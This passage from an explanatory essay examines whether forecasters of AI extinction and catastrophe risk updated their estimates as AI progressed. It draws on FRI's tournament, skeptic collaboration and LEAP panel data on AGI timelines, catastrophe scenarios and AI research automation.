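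The accuracy score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, which a larger sample would not fix. Someone who foresaw the progress in AI but overestimated green technology may get an average score. Accuracy also differs from expecting rapid growth, so to test the critics' claim, researchers would need to check whether the people who predicted the highest AI scores also gave the highest estimates of extinction risk. The near-zero correlation is better evidence about whose risk estimates to trust than about the critics' claim, and it favours neither side.

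The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Those results will show how well the participants forecast over eight years, which is still a short time compared with the period covered by a forecast for 2100.

### The skeptics before and after GPT-4

FRI's 2023 collaboration provides a small test of the critics' claim. All eleven skeptics had taken part in the tournament, so by October 2022 they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. ChatGPT came out the next month, and the more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023. When the collaboration began in April, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 0.10%.

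At least one skeptic now gave 3%, three times the limit that FRI had used to select the group. That person may have become more worried or been responding to the new question, which covered unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Over the next two months, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, but its median rose slightly.

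The skeptics had noticed how fast AI was progressing. When FRI asked them for the best arguments for higher risk, James wrote that AI had recently progressed much faster than expected and that there was reason to expect this to continue. Eve wrote that it had outpaced most forecasts, even fairly recent ones. Both were stating the other group's case, so they may have given the point little weight.

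The concerned group's mean estimate fell over the same two months, from 28.4% to 23.8%. If fear rose with each advance in AI, as in a simple version of the critics' account, the estimate should have risen. But the advances also brought new attention from governments, and GPT-4 was already available when participants started the project, so some of its effect on their estimates could have come before FRI asked for them.

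### What an expert panel measured twice

The best source of repeated forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Since the summer of 2025, the institute has regularly sent questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys the public.

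The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the first results from a question that the panel answered twice. Participants used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to estimate how much AI would affect society by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

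| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both rounds, so new recruits did not cause the change. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between them roughly halved. Individual forecasts changed less uniformly than the averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

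For this question, FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These forecasts don't show how far the panel's timelines moved, because FRI published no earlier dates from the panel for comparison.

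Combining those medians implies that the superforecasters see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 20.5% by 2050. The panel and the tournament asked different people different questions, but the panel's definition of AGI is demanding, so a looser definition is unlikely to explain the increase. Superforecasters now expect advanced AI no later than the experts do, whereas in the tournament they expected it fourteen years later than the experts did.

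AI progress kept surprising the panel while the survey was still open. FRI asked for the longest software task an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours.

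### The catastrophe question and the missing test

In the next round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, FRI asked the panel about catastrophe, which it defined as the tournament had, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for estimates under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's estimates in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

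| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts therefore thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely. The median expert also attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk to AI after rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% after slow progress. These estimates are clearer evidence than the 2023 conditional forecasts in one respect, because FRI asked for estimates under both scenarios instead of calculating one of them.

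This result gives the critics some support. The 10% and 2% are close to the tournament medians for the same event, which were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. In principle, two groups could disagree that much only because one was certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress.

The tournament groups were nowhere near that certain. AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and superforecasters gave 1%. If we treat those as their chances of rapid progress, assume slow progress otherwise and borrow the panel's risk estimates, the groups' overall figures would be

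9% × 10% + 91% × 2% = 2.7%

1% × 10% + 99% × 2% = 2.1%

Different expectations for 2030 would produce only a small part of the actual gap. The calculation is crude because Bostrom's judgement differs from FRI's rapid scenario, progress could be moderate, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. The rapid scenario also describes how capable AI is by a certain date, but doesn't specify whether AI got there by improving itself or how much further it would go.

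The panel's written reasons fit that reading. People with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society and governments have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

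FRI's published results from the two rounds include no extinction forecasts, and they include catastrophe forecasts only from the later round. They therefore can't show whether the people who raised their forecasts of AI's impact also raised their estimates of catastrophe, which would be the most direct test of the critics' claim.

If FRI repeats the catastrophe question, the answers may change only slightly. Suppose an expert considers only two scenarios and accepts the panel's risk estimates for them, 10% with rapid progress and 2% in the other. If the expert doubles the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their overall risk estimate should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. People who round to the nearest 5% might give the same answer both times.

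FRI would also need a reliable probability for the rapid scenario. In one question, participants predicted what share of panelists would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but FRI's first report on the panel presented their answers as the probabilities of each scenario. The two can differ, because someone can be 70% confident that progress will be slow and expect 90% of panelists to choose "slow" if it is. FRI revised the report after the blogger titotal and others pointed out the problem.

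### What forecasters expect of AI that does AI research

Beating a benchmark forecast is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless the new abilities help AI to improve AI. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a round of the panel in November and December 2025 around AI's ability to improve AI, and published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

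One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the latest set, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. According to a note beneath FRI's results, though, the set contained only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three of those. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in AI's overall ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

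The same experts expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. That is about 17% a year, which is fast for heavy industry but far from explosive. Whether that pace would hold back an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI researchers can achieve with better software on the same machines.

Writing software is only part of AI research. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model built around an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If coding took half of research time, making it instantaneous would at most double the speed of research. A self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI would also require AI to choose good experiments, interpret the results and find improvements quickly enough to offset the growing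 difficulty of finding more.

Evidence of automation doesn't settle what effects automation will have. In August 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted, under several hypothetical conditions, how much AI progress would accelerate and how it would affect society (METR, 2025). METR commissioned the forecasts because people disagreed about what its measurements of AI's research ability implied. Some thought that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic.

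### The 2023 questions in late 2026

The concerned and skeptic groups also said in advance how their risk estimates would change if AI made several advances by 2030. The table shows their median estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe for four ordinary measures of progress.

| Advance by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
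| AI writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 25% | 16% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 20% | 23.75% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI alone writes published review articles and popular apps | 21% | 21% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI assembles a complicated model car | 25% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Based on these answers, the skeptics' risk estimates should still be well below 1% after a series of AI successes. The concerned group's median risk estimate is lower if AI solves a famous mathematics problem than if it doesn't. FRI did not ask what people would think if several advances happened together, which is closer to what has happened since 2023.

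Progress in mathematics and programming has brought two of these questions closer to a yes, but only a result that meets FRI's conditions can settle them. The Olympiad medal does not count as solving an open problem, because Olympiad problems already have solutions. The question about open problems could well be among the first to resolve, given the advances in mathematics that even Klainerman accepts. An 80% success rate on three-hour programming tasks does not show that AI can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The question about articles and apps requires at least five review articles in well-ranked journals and five apps in Apple's top ten, all written by AI without any human contribution.

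The three questions most closely related to rapid capability growth have stricter conditions. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, far too slowly to count as transformative growth, although that question stays open until 2070. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve don't count as AI writing AI, because researchers set them to work on improving AI. The question requires a system to act unprompted and without permission, so a laboratory could hand almost all of its programming to AI and still not meet the condition.

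The answer to the question about fast efficiency gains is yes only if there is a hundredfold improvement within a month. In 2023, Xander, a concerned participant, estimated that AI was improving by about a factor of ten every two years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take four years, so AI could improve much faster than Xander estimated and the answer would still be no.

The question about the American economy requires growth to average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, which looks harder to achieve as time passes. If growth averaged 2.5% in the first four of those eight years, it would have to average about 5.5% in the last four.

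FRI has judged its panel's forecasts just as strictly. It asked when American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and both experts and superforecasters gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count the order because Anthropic had already released both models.

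### Why an unchanged estimate has two readings

Suppose a forecaster gave a 3% risk of extinction in 2022, watched AI beat the forecasts, and still gives 3%. The forecaster may now expect much more capable AI but remain confident that people can control it, in which case the estimate may never have depended much on how fast AI would improve. Or the forecaster may still expect progress to stall despite the evidence.

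Boris and Daniel, two hypothetical people, both start with a 3% estimate of extinction risk from AI. Boris gives an explosion in AI capabilities an 8% chance and thinks it would be very dangerous, while Daniel gives it a 50% chance and thinks people would probably survive. If new evidence persuades each of them to raise the chance of an explosion by ten percentage points, Boris's overall risk estimate should rise to 5.5% but Daniel's only to 3.4%. If both still answer 3%, Daniel may have rounded down, but Boris's answer is inconsistent with his other beliefs.

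An interviewer who asked only for the overall risk could not tell the men apart. The interviewer would have to ask each man, in both years, how likely an intelligence explosion was and how dangerous it would be, because someone who came to see an explosion as more likely but less dangerous could give the same overall risk both times.

Keeping the same view about an explosion in AI capabilities is not always a mistake either. People may think that high test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, as McCluskey suspected many superforecasters did, or they may have expected rapid progress all along. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter, although they felt somewhat more confident in them. People whose timelines were already this short may have roughly predicted the results that surprised others.

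Karger and colleagues suggest that one reason for the stalemate in the tournament was that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. This habit could also keep estimates of extinction risk from changing. It fits the panel's superforecasters less well, because they raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did over nine months. If their estimates of catastrophe turn out not to have risen too, it will be hard to argue that they had ignored the progress in AI.
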